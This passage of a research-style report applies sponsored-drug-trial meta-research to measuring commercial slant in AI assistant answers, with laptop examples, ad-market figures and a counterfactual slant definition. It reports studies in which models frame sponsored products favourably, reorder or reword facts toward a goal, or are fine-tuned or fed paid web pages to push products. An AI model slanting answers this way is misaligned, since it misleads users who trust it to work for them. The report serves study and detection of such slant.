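# Detecting Commercial Slant in AI Answers with Methods from Research on Sponsored Medical Trials

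## Sponsored trials, and how money reaches an AI answer

Commercial slant is a systematic tilt in an AI assistant's answers towards a company that stands to gain from them. It comes from what the assistant compares, what it leaves out and how it words the rest. Every sentence of a slanted answer may be true. If someone asks which running shoe to buy and gets three accurate paragraphs about one brand, fact-checking won't catch the slant.

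Commercial slant is an older problem in medicine. Drug companies pay for a large share of the trials that test their own drugs, and the conclusions of those trials favour the company's drug more often than those of independent trials do. Over several decades, researchers have worked out how this can happen without anybody faking data, and how to measure it. Their methods are an obvious starting point for testing AI models. In both settings, "sponsor" means the party with money at stake: whoever pays for the trial, or whoever gains commercially if an AI answer favours its product.

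### How a drug trial works

In a randomised trial, researchers assign each patient by chance to one of two or more treatments and later compare how the groups fare. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, including things nobody recorded. Where possible, researchers also use blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, so that their hopes do not affect what they report.

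Suppose a company has a new pill for high blood pressure. Before the first patient enrols, somebody writes a protocol that settles most of the important choices. It specifies which patients will be treated, how ill they must be, how long treatment will last, and which treatment the new pill will be compared with (the comparator). Suppose the new pill lowers blood pressure by 10 points and a placebo, or dummy pill, by 4, while the standard older drug lowers it by 11 points at full dose and 7 at half dose. Depending on the comparator, the company can truthfully report a 6-point advantage over placebo or a 3-point advantage over the older drug at half dose. Only a trial against the full dose would show that the older drug works slightly better, and the company is not obliged to fund one.

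The protocol also specifies the trial's outcomes, including the primary outcome, which is the main measure used to judge the trial, and the date on which researchers will measure it. Fixing the primary outcome in advance matters because researchers who check many outcomes are likely to find an apparent success by chance. If a drug does nothing and they check twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to enter a trial in a public registry before it starts, so anyone can compare the plan with the published article. Even so, researchers can choose an outcome that makes a drug look more useful than it is. Blood pressure is quick to measure, but patients care about strokes, and a drug can improve blood pressure without doing much to prevent strokes.

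The results come next, followed by the written conclusion. Many doctors read little more than the last two sentences of the abstract, the summary at the start of the article. In those sentences, the authors can write "effective and well tolerated" or "slightly better than placebo, with more dizziness", and no calculation determines which. Researchers call it "spin" when the wording makes results look more favourable than the data support.

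A company that funds a trial can influence nearly all of these steps. It decides which question and which comparator to fund. Its staff often help to draft the protocol, hold the data, run the analysis and write the article, and the company may decide whether an article appears at all. Ethics committees, drug regulators and journal reviewers limit this influence to varying degrees. The sponsor has the least influence while the trial is running, because randomisation and blinding follow standard procedures and tampering with them is fraud. So a sponsored trial can pass every check on how well the researchers ran it, even if the choices made before the first patient enrolled and after the last one finished all favour the sponsor.

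Meta-research uses published studies as data to examine how researchers designed, reported and biased them. In a typical project, the investigators collect every trial of a class of drugs. Two people independently read each trial and record who paid for it, the comparator and its dose, which outcomes the article reports, whether the results favour the drug, and whether the conclusion does. The investigators then compare sponsored trials with independent ones. Other projects compare registry entries with the published articles, or abstracts with the results tables they are supposed to summarise.

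This research has a built-in weakness because sponsors aren't randomly assigned to trials. A company may mainly fund trials of drugs it already expects to do well, so a gap between sponsored and independent trials need not come from bias. Meta-researchers can adjust for this but can't eliminate it. With an AI model they could, by asking the same question again and changing only the sponsor.

### How a model produces an answer, and where money gets in

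A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text goes on. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. For an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is

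P(answer) = P(y₁ | c, θ) × P(y₂ | c, y₁, θ) × P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂, θ) × …

Here c is the context, which is all the text the model is given. It consists of the user's question, the earlier conversation, any web pages that a search tool has fetched, and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company running the assistant that the user does not normally see. θ is the weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers first train the model on general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or on ratings of its answers.

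Apart from chance and any filter that a company applies afterwards, the answer depends only on c and θ, so anyone who wants to slant it has to change one of them. An advertisement that the software displays below the finished text doesn't change either one.

The easiest way to introduce commercial slant into an AI answer is through the system prompt. A travel company that builds its assistant on another company's model can add a line asking it to favour a partner airline, and remove that line the same afternoon. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment on 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after a mild instruction of this kind.

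Fine-tuning costs more than prompting and leaves less evidence. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes Phi-4-Ads, an open model that researchers fine-tuned on their own advertising dataset to serve ads and adapt them to the user's preferences. A model like that needs no instruction in its context, so a leaked system prompt would reveal nothing. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users without access to training data or fine-tuning cannot audit whether a company has tuned answers to favour a product. That seems right for a single user with a single answer, but outsiders can put thousands of questions to a model and look for a pattern. Without an untuned version of the same model for comparison, they will struggle to show what caused it.

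Money can also influence AI answers through the open web. Many assistants search before they answer, and the pages they fetch go into the context. Vendors now sell "generative engine optimization" (GEO), which means writing and placing pages so that assistants will pick them up. For *GEOHunter* (2026), researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, then used the accounts that published them to trace other accounts in the vendor's network. They could be certain an article was a paid placement only if they had ordered it themselves. Paid placements can slant an answer even though the company that runs the assistant receives none of the money and may be unaware of them.

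The model can also write an advertisement into the answer itself, as a sentence or two. *LLMAdBench* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard test, built on human preferences about such advertising. People compare two versions of a response and choose, among other things, which flows more naturally, which has the more noticeable ad, and which feels less manipulative. The first two criteria conflict, because an ad that nobody finds disruptive is quite likely one that fewer people notice. A company that tuned its system only for smooth reading would drift towards advertising that users mistake for advice.

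Finally, a model's answers may favor its maker's own products, such as subscriptions, cloud computing, and perhaps phones or a browser, without anyone paying for it. This preference could come from a deliberate instruction or from training text that happens to contain a lot of the company's marketing, and a reader couldn't tell which from the answer alone.

### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

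ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, now carries ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began testing them on February 9 with adult users in the United States on the Free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. It announced in March that it would extend the pilot to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by August 11 it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The more expensive tiers have no ads. An ad normally appears below the response and, according to an OpenAI help page, consists of the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a description, an image and a landing page. The company keeps trying other positions, and in October *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that it was testing ads shown while users wait for a reply.

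An auction decides which ad to show. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises OpenAI's documentation, which describes a second-price auction, where the winner's payment depends on the runner-up's bid, and says that relevance to the conversation counts as well as money. Advertisers describe in ordinary language the conversations in which they want to appear, rather than bidding on keywords as in search advertising. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns of the conversation, matches ads to it and runs the auction.

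*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses in June, with the lowest rate, 6.7%, for prompts about games. The rate is higher for commercial questions. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) described a test by the firm SE Ranking with 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, in which 25 to 30% of commercial queries drew an ad, about the same as in Google's AI Mode. One ad in seven was a poor match for the conversation. In September, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported a much higher rate for video gaming than any of these.

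The two gaming figures may be compatible, because one counts responses and the other counts chats. If each response has a 6.7% chance of carrying an ad, independently of the others, a chat with nine responses has a 46% chance of carrying at least one. Ads also became more common over the summer, which probably explains part of the gap. Companies that sell marketing tools did much of the counting, and they have some interest in ChatGPT ads looking important. The figures are good enough to show that ads are routine on shopping questions, but not to show precisely how often they appear.

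There is less academic evidence. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. The three had published a study on the subject with Ro Encarnación in August, which Communicate Online describes in *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The team created 91 simulated accounts representing users of different incomes and racial groups, ran 335 prompts across more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retail and information companies placed about 57% of the ads.

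Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one were 2% lower. If that relation holds along the whole range, the odds at an income $50,000 higher are a little over a third as large. The team could not explain this pattern, which might reflect deliberate targeting by OpenAI, differences between the simulated conversations, or something else. They found no significant relation with race, but the sample was too small to settle the matter. They also found that the ads were clearly separate from the response text.

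That agrees with what OpenAI promises. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists "answer independence" among five principles and says that ads do not influence answers and are always separate and labelled. On another help page, OpenAI adds that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. By this account, the conversation determines the ad, but the ad touches neither the context nor the weights. An outsider can see whether ads are separated from answers on the screen, but checking whether the answers are independent is harder, because an answer could be slanted even when the ad is clearly separated from it.

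OpenAI's January announcement adds a complication, because it suggested that users might soon be able to ask questions about an ad. An assistant that answers such questions presumably has to read the ad, which then stays in its context.

OpenAI has also changed its limits on subject matter. In February it ruled out ads near health, mental health and politics. By August it was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the first concerns where ads may appear and the second what they may sell, but the limits are clearly loosening.

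Google places ads closer to the answer. Its *About ads and AI Overviews* allows ads above, below or within AI Overviews, the generated summaries in ordinary search results. Ads within an Overview are allowed only in English in twelve countries, and not for healthcare, finance, politics and some other fields. Advertisers cannot opt out of appearing inside an Overview, and Google's reports do not show them when they did. Google goes further in AI Mode, the conversational version of search. Its *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of "Highlighted Answers", which can include an ad in AI Mode's list of recommendations. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) describes a paid listing, tagged "Sponsored", among the unpaid recommendations in the middle of a generated response.

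According to the same announcement, Google's Gemini model will write an "independent" explainer inside some of these ads. For shopping ads in search, Gemini will write a text on why the product may be the right choice. Such a text could hardly be even-handed, though readers who recognise it as an ad have fair warning. Google promises to label the new AI Mode ads "Sponsored", but neither the announcement nor the help page on AI Overviews includes a statement like OpenAI's that ads do not affect the answers. The Gemini app, Google's separate assistant, was free of ads in December 2025, when a Google vice president denied a press report of plans to introduce them and said there were "no current plans to change that" (9to5Google, 2025). As of May 2026, Microsoft's documentation describes paid ads as separate from the organic response.

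Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises to keep Claude free of advertising, including sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on responses, and product placements that the user did not ask for. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertising would go through the likely causes, while one funded by advertising also has a reason to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic objects even to ads that stay outside the answer, because they reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer. (OpenAI's principles state that it does not optimise for time spent.) Anthropic competes with OpenAI and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the pledge is also good marketing, and the company leaves itself room to revisit it openly. The argument about incentives does not depend on who makes it.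 If a company trained its model with advertising revenue in view, that incentive would affect the weights, and the answers could shift without any advertiser intervening.

Regulators have long dealt with the questions that labelled ads beside an answer raise about privacy, targeting and whether people notice the label. Influence on the answer itself carries no label, and it reaches even users who ignore every ad. From here on, this report covers that influence, whichever route it takes.

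## What slant is, and how it differs from error and from honest preference

In an invented example, a student asks an AI assistant which laptop to buy for lectures and essays. The campus shop stocks two models, the Alder and the Birch, and six facts are relevant to the choice.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Price with 512 GB of storage | $1,150 | $850 |
| Price with 1 TB of storage | not sold | $1,250 |
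| Weight | 1.1 kg | 1.5 kg |
| Screen brightness | 500 nits | 350 nits |
| Battery life | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Replacement battery | $220, fitted by the maker | $70, fitted by the owner |

Sensible advisers could disagree about which to recommend. Suppose the Alder's maker pays the company running the assistant. The assistant could then push the student towards the Alder in at least three ways without saying anything false.

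It could choose a comparison that favors the Alder: "At $1,150, the Alder costs $100 less than the 1 TB Birch. It is also lighter and has a brighter screen, though its battery lasts four hours less and costs $220 to replace." This answer includes the battery's drawbacks. But someone who writes essays doesn't need a terabyte of storage, and the Birch she would actually buy is $300 cheaper than the Alder.

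It could give the student the correct prices but leave out battery life, as in this answer: "The Alder weighs 1.1 kg against the Birch's 1.5 kg and has a brighter screen, so it's the better one to carry between lectures. It costs $1,150, and the Birch costs $850."

Or it could give her all six facts but slant the wording: "For $1,150 you get a featherlight 1.1 kg, a brilliant 500-nit screen and a battery that takes you through a ten-hour day. The maker will fit a new one for $220. The Birch starts at $850, or $1,250 with 1 TB, but it's a hefty 1.5 kg with a dim 350-nit screen. It does run for 14 hours, and you can change the battery yourself for $70."

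These techniques overlap, since choosing one comparator means leaving out another, but they are worth separating because they get past different checks. An auditor who checks only for the facts about the Alder will find the comparison answer complete, and one who checks for all six facts will pass the wording answer.

### How true sentences mislead

The standard account of how this works is the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice argued that people treat a conversation as a joint effort and expect each contribution to serve the conversation's purpose. He sorted these expectations into four groups of maxims. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose requires, and perhaps no more. Relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

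Listeners who assume that a speaker follows these maxims will infer things that the speaker never said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* retells his example of a driver who is low on petrol and hears that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the station is open, though nobody said so, because the remark would be pointless if it were shut. Grice called such an inference an implicature. The speaker can cancel it by adding "but I don't know whether it's open". A speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, because the listener keeps drawing inferences as if the speaker were following it.

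The student does the same with the assistant's answers about laptops. When it compares the Alder with the 1 TB Birch, she assumes that this is the relevant rival and concludes that the Alder is the cheaper choice. When it doesn't mention batteries, she assumes that they don't differ enough to matter. Loaded wording is harder to classify. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which derives its test scenarios from the maxims, counts unsupported praise as a breach of quality, although wording might seem to fall under manner.

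Implicature depends on trust, so the same sentence misleads people more when it comes from a speaker they trust. Grice allowed that two people can cooperate while their ultimate aims conflict, as when they mend a car that only one of them will drive away in. A customer knows that she and a salesperson are in roughly that position, so she is skeptical of what she hears. Users of an assistant are probably much less skeptical, because they assume it is working for them.

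None of the three answers is a lie on the usual philosophical definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it. In one example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a false implicature or simply misleading. Omissions aren't lies on this definition either, because a lie requires a statement. Some philosophers disagree with this definition and say a true statement is also a lie if it implies something the speaker believes is false.

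Lying is usually defined by what the speaker believes and intends, but people dispute whether a language model believes or intends anything. Deception in a broader sense may not require intent, and the philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, says it can be inadvertent. It is easier to test a model for its effect on the listener than for its beliefs or intentions, and consumer law also largely looks at the effect.

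### What the law asks

The *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC need not show that anyone was deceived, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough.

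The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An omission can therefore be deceptive even if every statement is literally accurate, if the statements create a belief that the missing information would correct. But not every omission is deceptive, even if consumers would have benefited from the information. The FTC presumes that information about cost, safety and whether a product works is material, and says that information about durability or performance is likely to be. So the answer that calls the Alder "the better one to carry between lectures" but doesn't mention the battery could plausibly be deceptive.

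The FTC would probably not act against the wording answer, because it generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and "featherlight" is a very common exaggeration. That leniency makes sense when consumers recognise sales talk, but it is harder to justify when the words come from an apparently impartial adviser. The FTC does act against opinions that are not honestly held.

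European law is similar. Under Article 6 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a practice can mislead through its overall presentation "even if the information is factually correct". Under Article 7, a trader misleads by omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information, giving it unclearly or too late, or failing to identify a commercial purpose that isn't apparent from the context also counts as an omission. Courts must allow for the limits of the medium, so an omission is easier to excuse on a billboard than in a chatbot's answer, which has room for more detail. The directive also restates the conditions for comparative advertising, under which the products must meet the same needs and the features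 compared must be material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The price of a 1 TB Birch is verifiable but hardly representative for this student.

Both legal tests depend on whether the consumer would have chosen differently if she had known. That is difficult to establish for one student and harder for millions of different conversations. It is much easier to test whether the model would have answered differently if nobody had been paying.

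### The counterfactual definition

For a product A, this gives a definition of slant that a tester can measure:

slant(A) = P(answer favours A | A sponsored) − P(answer favours A | A not sponsored)

Both probabilities refer to the same model, question and product facts, and only the sponsorship changes. Suppose a tester asks the student's question 200 times with the Alder sponsored and 200 times with no sponsor, and the assistant recommends the Alder 130 times with the sponsorship and 80 times without it. The estimated slant is 65% − 40%, or 25 percentage points. Models answer with some randomness, so the estimate has a margin of error, here about 10 points either way. Slant in this sense is a property of a model under given conditions, not of a single answer, because each of the 130 recommendations might have come up without the sponsorship.

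"Not sponsored" can mean that nobody pays or that the rival pays, and the measured slant differs between the two. If the assistant recommends the Alder only 20% of the time when the Birch's maker is the sponsor, the gap between the two sponsored conditions is 45 points, because it includes slant toward each laptop. The baseline here is a condition with no sponsor unless stated otherwise.

People can apply the definition without agreeing on what a neutral answer would be. The student's advisers may argue about whether weight matters more than price, but the maker's payment doesn't change how much the Alder weighs or how long it runs. If the answer changes with the payment, it depends on something irrelevant to which laptop suits her. If the tester assigns the sponsorship at random, the payment also can't be a sign of quality, as it may be in drug trials.

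Random assignment also makes a shortcut possible. Suppose the tester sponsors the Alder in half of the trials and the Birch in the other half, and every answer favours one of the two. Let a be the rate at which answers favour the Alder when its own maker pays, and b the rate at which they favour it when the Birch's maker pays. The share of answers that favour whichever laptop has the sponsor is then

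½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

If sponsorship makes no difference, a equals b and the share is one half, even for a model that recommends the Birch nine times out of ten. Wu and colleagues used this reasoning in a flight-booking experiment with randomly chosen sponsors. They argued that a purely informative source should present the sponsored flight as better at most half the time, since some flights tie and the sponsored ones cost far more. In about 95% of the cases where Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight, it framed that flight more positively than the one the user had asked for. The researchers found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers from any of the models.

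The tester needs to define "favours" before the test begins. The simplest definition is that the answer recommends A, but the tester can use any other score instead and take the difference in average scores. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) score how models present evidence. They gave models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary twice. One system prompt was neutral, while the other gave the model a role in an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. They scored each summary on which facts it included, how much text it gave them, their order, whether it kept the numbers, and its wording.

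Their inclusion score is the share of favourable facts that an answer includes minus the share of adverse facts it includes. In the laptop example, three facts favour the Alder: its weight, its screen, and the price of the 1 TB Birch, which makes the Alder look cheap. The answer that leaves out the batteries includes two of these and one of the three adverse facts, so it scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The answer slanted through its wording includes all six facts and so scores zero, although it leans at least as heavily.

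Giannouris and colleagues found mostly that second pattern. Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the summaries included about 99% of both favourable and adverse facts, with or without a goal. With a goal, all 12 configurations shifted towards putting favourable facts first, 11 of them significantly. The wording also became significantly more favourable in all 12, by an average of 0.20 on a scale where each mention of a fact scores −1, 0 or 1. This is equivalent to one mention in five moving from neutral to favourable. Including everything may be easier when the prompt supplies exactly six facts than when the model must select the facts about a laptop itself, so omission could well be more common in ordinary use. The neutral prompt, unlike the one with a goal, also told models to use only the supplied facts, so the goal was not quite the only difference between the prompts.

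A test for slant should keep company names where they are and change only which company is the sponsor. Otherwise it will confuse the effect of payment with the effect of a well-known name. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, a Microsoft study, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge an advertisement differently depending on the advertiser. They replaced the advertiser's name in the title, description and web address and changed nothing else. They excluded searches that mentioned a company, because someone searching for one shop has a good reason to prefer its ad. Some well-known names did better even though nothing marked them as sponsors.

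### What a difference cannot show

If an assistant recommends the Alder 90% of the time with or without a sponsor, its slant is zero. This preference may be a sound judgement, or the assistant may have learned it from thousands of pages of Alder marketing. The formula can't distinguish these cases, because a tilt present in every condition cancels out.

A measured slant of zero can only rule out slant from the kind of sponsorship that the tester varied. Adding and removing a line in the system prompt won't reveal slant that comes from fine-tuning or from paid web pages. To detect that slant, the tester has to vary the model or the pages. An assistant that favours its own maker's products may have no unsponsored version to compare it with.

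Even a correctly chosen comparison can understate slant. If a model already recommends the Alder 98% of the time, sponsorship can raise that rate by at most two percentage points. The average effect across many users can also be small even when the effect on some of them is large.

### Error, flattery, advocacy and honest preference

An answer that gives the Birch's weight as 2 kg is wrong, and a fact-checker can catch it. If such errors appear mainly when the Alder's maker is paying, they are a different problem from slant, and a worse one. The formula would still count them, since a false weight can change a recommendation as easily as leaving out the battery can. Testers therefore need to check facts and report false statements separately.

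Flattery favours whatever the user already prefers. If the student says she loves the Alder and the assistant finds reasons to agree, it would presumably have done the same for the Birch. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) lists ten "hidden intentions" and puts commercial manipulation in a separate category from mirroring or flattering the user. A tester can separate slant from flattery by changing only the sponsor to detect slant, and only the student's stated favourite to detect flattery.

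An open advocate can recommend a product without slanting the evidence. Suppose the assistant says that the Alder's maker pays for its advice, recommends the Alder, and then sets out all six facts plainly, including the $300 saving on the Birch. A tester who counts only recommendations can't distinguish this from slant, but one who also scores inclusion, order and wording can. For that reason, Giannouris and colleagues don't treat persuasion as a failure in itself.

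A preference that the evidence supports is the easiest to recognise. If the student has $900 to spend, a good assistant will recommend the Birch nearly every time, and will keep doing so after the Alder's maker starts to pay.

### Hard cases

Sometimes the sponsored product is the best one. A student with a bad back and plenty of money should probably buy the Alder, and if the assistant recommends it to her 95% of the time without a sponsor and 96% with one, sponsorship has hardly changed the recommendation. It may still have changed how the assistant presents the product. An assistant that mentions the $220 battery when nobody pays and leaves it out when the maker pays is slanting its answers, even though its advice is right.

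Some slant is unintended. A developer might write "mention partner products where relevant", expecting only a mention, and find that the model also praises the partner's screen. Srivastav and colleagues note that training that rewards a model for pleasing people can accidentally produce manipulative patterns. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but it isn't part of the formula. Similarly, the European Union's directive lets courts or authorities prohibit a misleading practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

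An answer can still be slanted when its sponsorship is disclosed. The student who sees a "Sponsored" label knows to be careful, but she doesn't learn from it that the Birch runs four hours longer, and she can't know how much to discount the answer. The FTC warns that disclaimers and fine print may not correct a misleading message. Disclosure makes slant more honest, and it may be enough when sponsorship changed only which of two good products came first, but it can't replace a missing material fact.

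In the last case, the Alder and the Birch are identical except for the name on the lid, and the assistant recommends the Alder 50% of the time without a sponsor and 80% with one. No student ends up with a worse laptop. The FTC would have trouble finding an injury, since it treats a difference between products as immaterial if consumers don't care about it. The EU directive leaves practices that harm only competitors to other laws. Yet the Birch's maker has lost 30 recommendations in every 100 for reasons unrelated to its laptop, and may have to start paying too. The formula gives a slant of 30 points, which seems right, because the size of a slant is a separate question from how much harm it does. The harm here falls on a competitor, and perhaps later on everyone who buys a laptop.

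### If all selection is framing

A more basic objection is that neutrality is impossible. Nobody can describe two laptops in a hundred words without choosing what to mention, what to put first and what to call it. Communication scholars have long treated such choices as framing; Giannouris and colleagues cite Robert Entman's argument that communicators shape interpretation by selecting and emphasising parts of reality. On this view, if every answer involves framing, calling one slanted only means that the critic would have framed it differently.

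The premise is correct, and because of it, any measure that scored answers by their distance from a neutral one would fail. The counterfactual definition instead measures the difference between two framings by the same model. Two people can disagree about whether price or weight should come first and still agree that the model put price first until the Alder's maker started paying.

Somebody still has to decide that "hefty" counts against the Birch and that battery life is material while the colour of the lid is not. A judge who is too generous to the Alder in every answer does little damage, because a constant error drops out of the difference. But a poor list of facts can hide a real change. If battery life isn't on the list, the tester won't notice when answers stop mentioning it. The FTC presumes that some kinds of information are material, and otherwise looks for evidence of what consumers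 care about, such as a reliable survey. It takes their preferences as given, whether or not those preferences are objectively justified. A tester can likewise ask students what they would want to know about a laptop, and fix the list before looking at any answers.

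## The sponsorship effect in medical research

Researchers call the gap between the results of sponsored and independent trials the sponsorship effect. They have found it many times but still disagree about what causes it.

### Counting favourable trials

Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, reviewed 30 studies of how funding relates to drug research. Sixteen of them examined the outcomes of clinical trials or of meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. In 13 of the 16, industry-funded research favoured the funder's product more often, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The team pooled 18 comparisons, including some of cost-effectiveness studies, and found an odds ratio of 4.05 (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51) for results favouring the funder.

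That does not mean "four times as likely", as one of the pooled comparisons shows. Yaphe and colleagues counted the positive outcomes in drug trials published in five major medical journals between 1992 and 1994.

| | Positive | Not positive | Total | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funding | 181 | 28 | 209 | 86.6% |
| No industry funding | 62 | 34 | 96 | 64.6% |

A risk ratio divides the share of positive trials in one group by the share in the other. "Risk" here means probability, even when the outcome is one the sponsor hopes for. An odds ratio first converts each share to odds, the number of positive trials divided by the number of other trials, and then divides one group's odds by the other's.

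risk ratio = (181/209) ÷ (62/96) = 0.866 ÷ 0.646 ≈ 1.34

odds ratio = (181/28) ÷ (62/34) = 6.46 ÷ 1.82 ≈ 3.5

Trials with industry funding were about a third more likely to be positive than those without it, and the same counts give an odds ratio of 3.5. Odds ratios and risk ratios differ more when the outcome is common. Nearly two-thirds of the trials without industry funding were positive, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.55 even if every industry-funded trial had been positive.

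Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has reviewed research on how industry sponsorship relates to study outcomes. The 2012 version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh, Sismondo and colleagues, covered 48 papers, and the 2017 update by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues covered 75. Those 75 papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives the review's risk ratios comparing sponsored studies with others, with 95% confidence intervals.

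| Favourable to the product | 2012 version | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy | 1.24 (1.14 to 1.35) | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Results on harms | 1.87 (1.54 to 2.27) | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Conclusions | 1.31 (1.20 to 1.44) | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies report favourable efficacy results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The figures for efficacy and conclusions changed little when the reviewers added 27 papers. The figure for harms, which rests on four papers, no longer shows a clear difference because its confidence interval now includes 1. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. They also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies.

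The gap is much wider when the rival company sponsors the other trials. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013) reports the 2012 review's finding that results were 4.64 times as likely to favour the tested drug when its own maker paid for the trial as when the comparator's maker did, and conclusions were 5.90 times as likely. The evidence on results is thin, coming from three papers on 151 drug studies, and the interval runs from 2.08 to 10.32. But the direction makes sense because, as with the Alder and the Birch, comparing two sponsored conditions adds together the tilts towards both products. Among antipsychotics, this has led to circular results, with each company's drug ahead in its own trials.

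A favourable conclusion is justified if the drug really did better, so Als-Nielsen and colleagues (2003) took trial results into account when they compared the conclusions of 370 trials in *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*. Trial authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with nonprofit funding, 35% of those with mixed funding and 51% of those with for-profit funding. After the team adjusted for the drug's effect and adverse events in the trial, sample size, type of comparator, methodological quality, and when and where the article appeared, the odds of a recommendation were 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding as with nonprofit funding (confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4).

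The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 5.5, so the adjustment hardly changed it. Trials with similar results led to different recommendations depending on who had funded them. This is the closest match in this literature to a slanted AI answer, where the facts are right but the advice is still biased.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2018) republished the 2017 Cochrane figures in a journal. Researchers have since turned from counting favourable trials to asking whether sponsored trials report larger effects. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues reviewed the studies that had tried to measure this. In *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues merged the data behind such studies into one database for the COMFIT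 project, partly because the earlier studies were often at risk of confounding and reporting bias. Meta-research can have reporting bias of its own, because someone who compares trials by funder and finds no difference may not publish the result.

### Why quality checklists miss it

Poor methods do not seem to explain the sponsorship effect. Low-quality trials do exaggerate the benefits of treatment, by an average of 34% according to research that Lexchin and colleagues cite. But none of the 13 studies in their review that examined methods found industry-funded research to be worse, and four of the nine that ran statistical tests found it better. The 2017 Cochrane reviewers found no difference in how researchers had randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, with a risk ratio of 1.25. The reviewers concluded that the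 sponsorship effect comes from biases that standard risk-of-bias tools cannot explain.

A risk-of-bias tool is a checklist for judging whether the way researchers ran a trial could have distorted its result. In *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, Naci, Dias and Ades (2014) used Cochrane's version to score 183 trials of statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, on six items.

| What the assessors asked | Trials rated high quality, out of 183 |
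|---|---|
| Did blinding keep patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment? | 112 |
| Did the method of random assignment produce comparable groups? | 54 |
| Did the researchers make it impossible to foresee a patient's group? | 24 |
| Did blinding extend to the people who assessed the outcome? | 70 |
| Does the article account for missing data and patients who left? | 95 |
| Does it report the usual harms and keep to the planned outcomes? | 127 |

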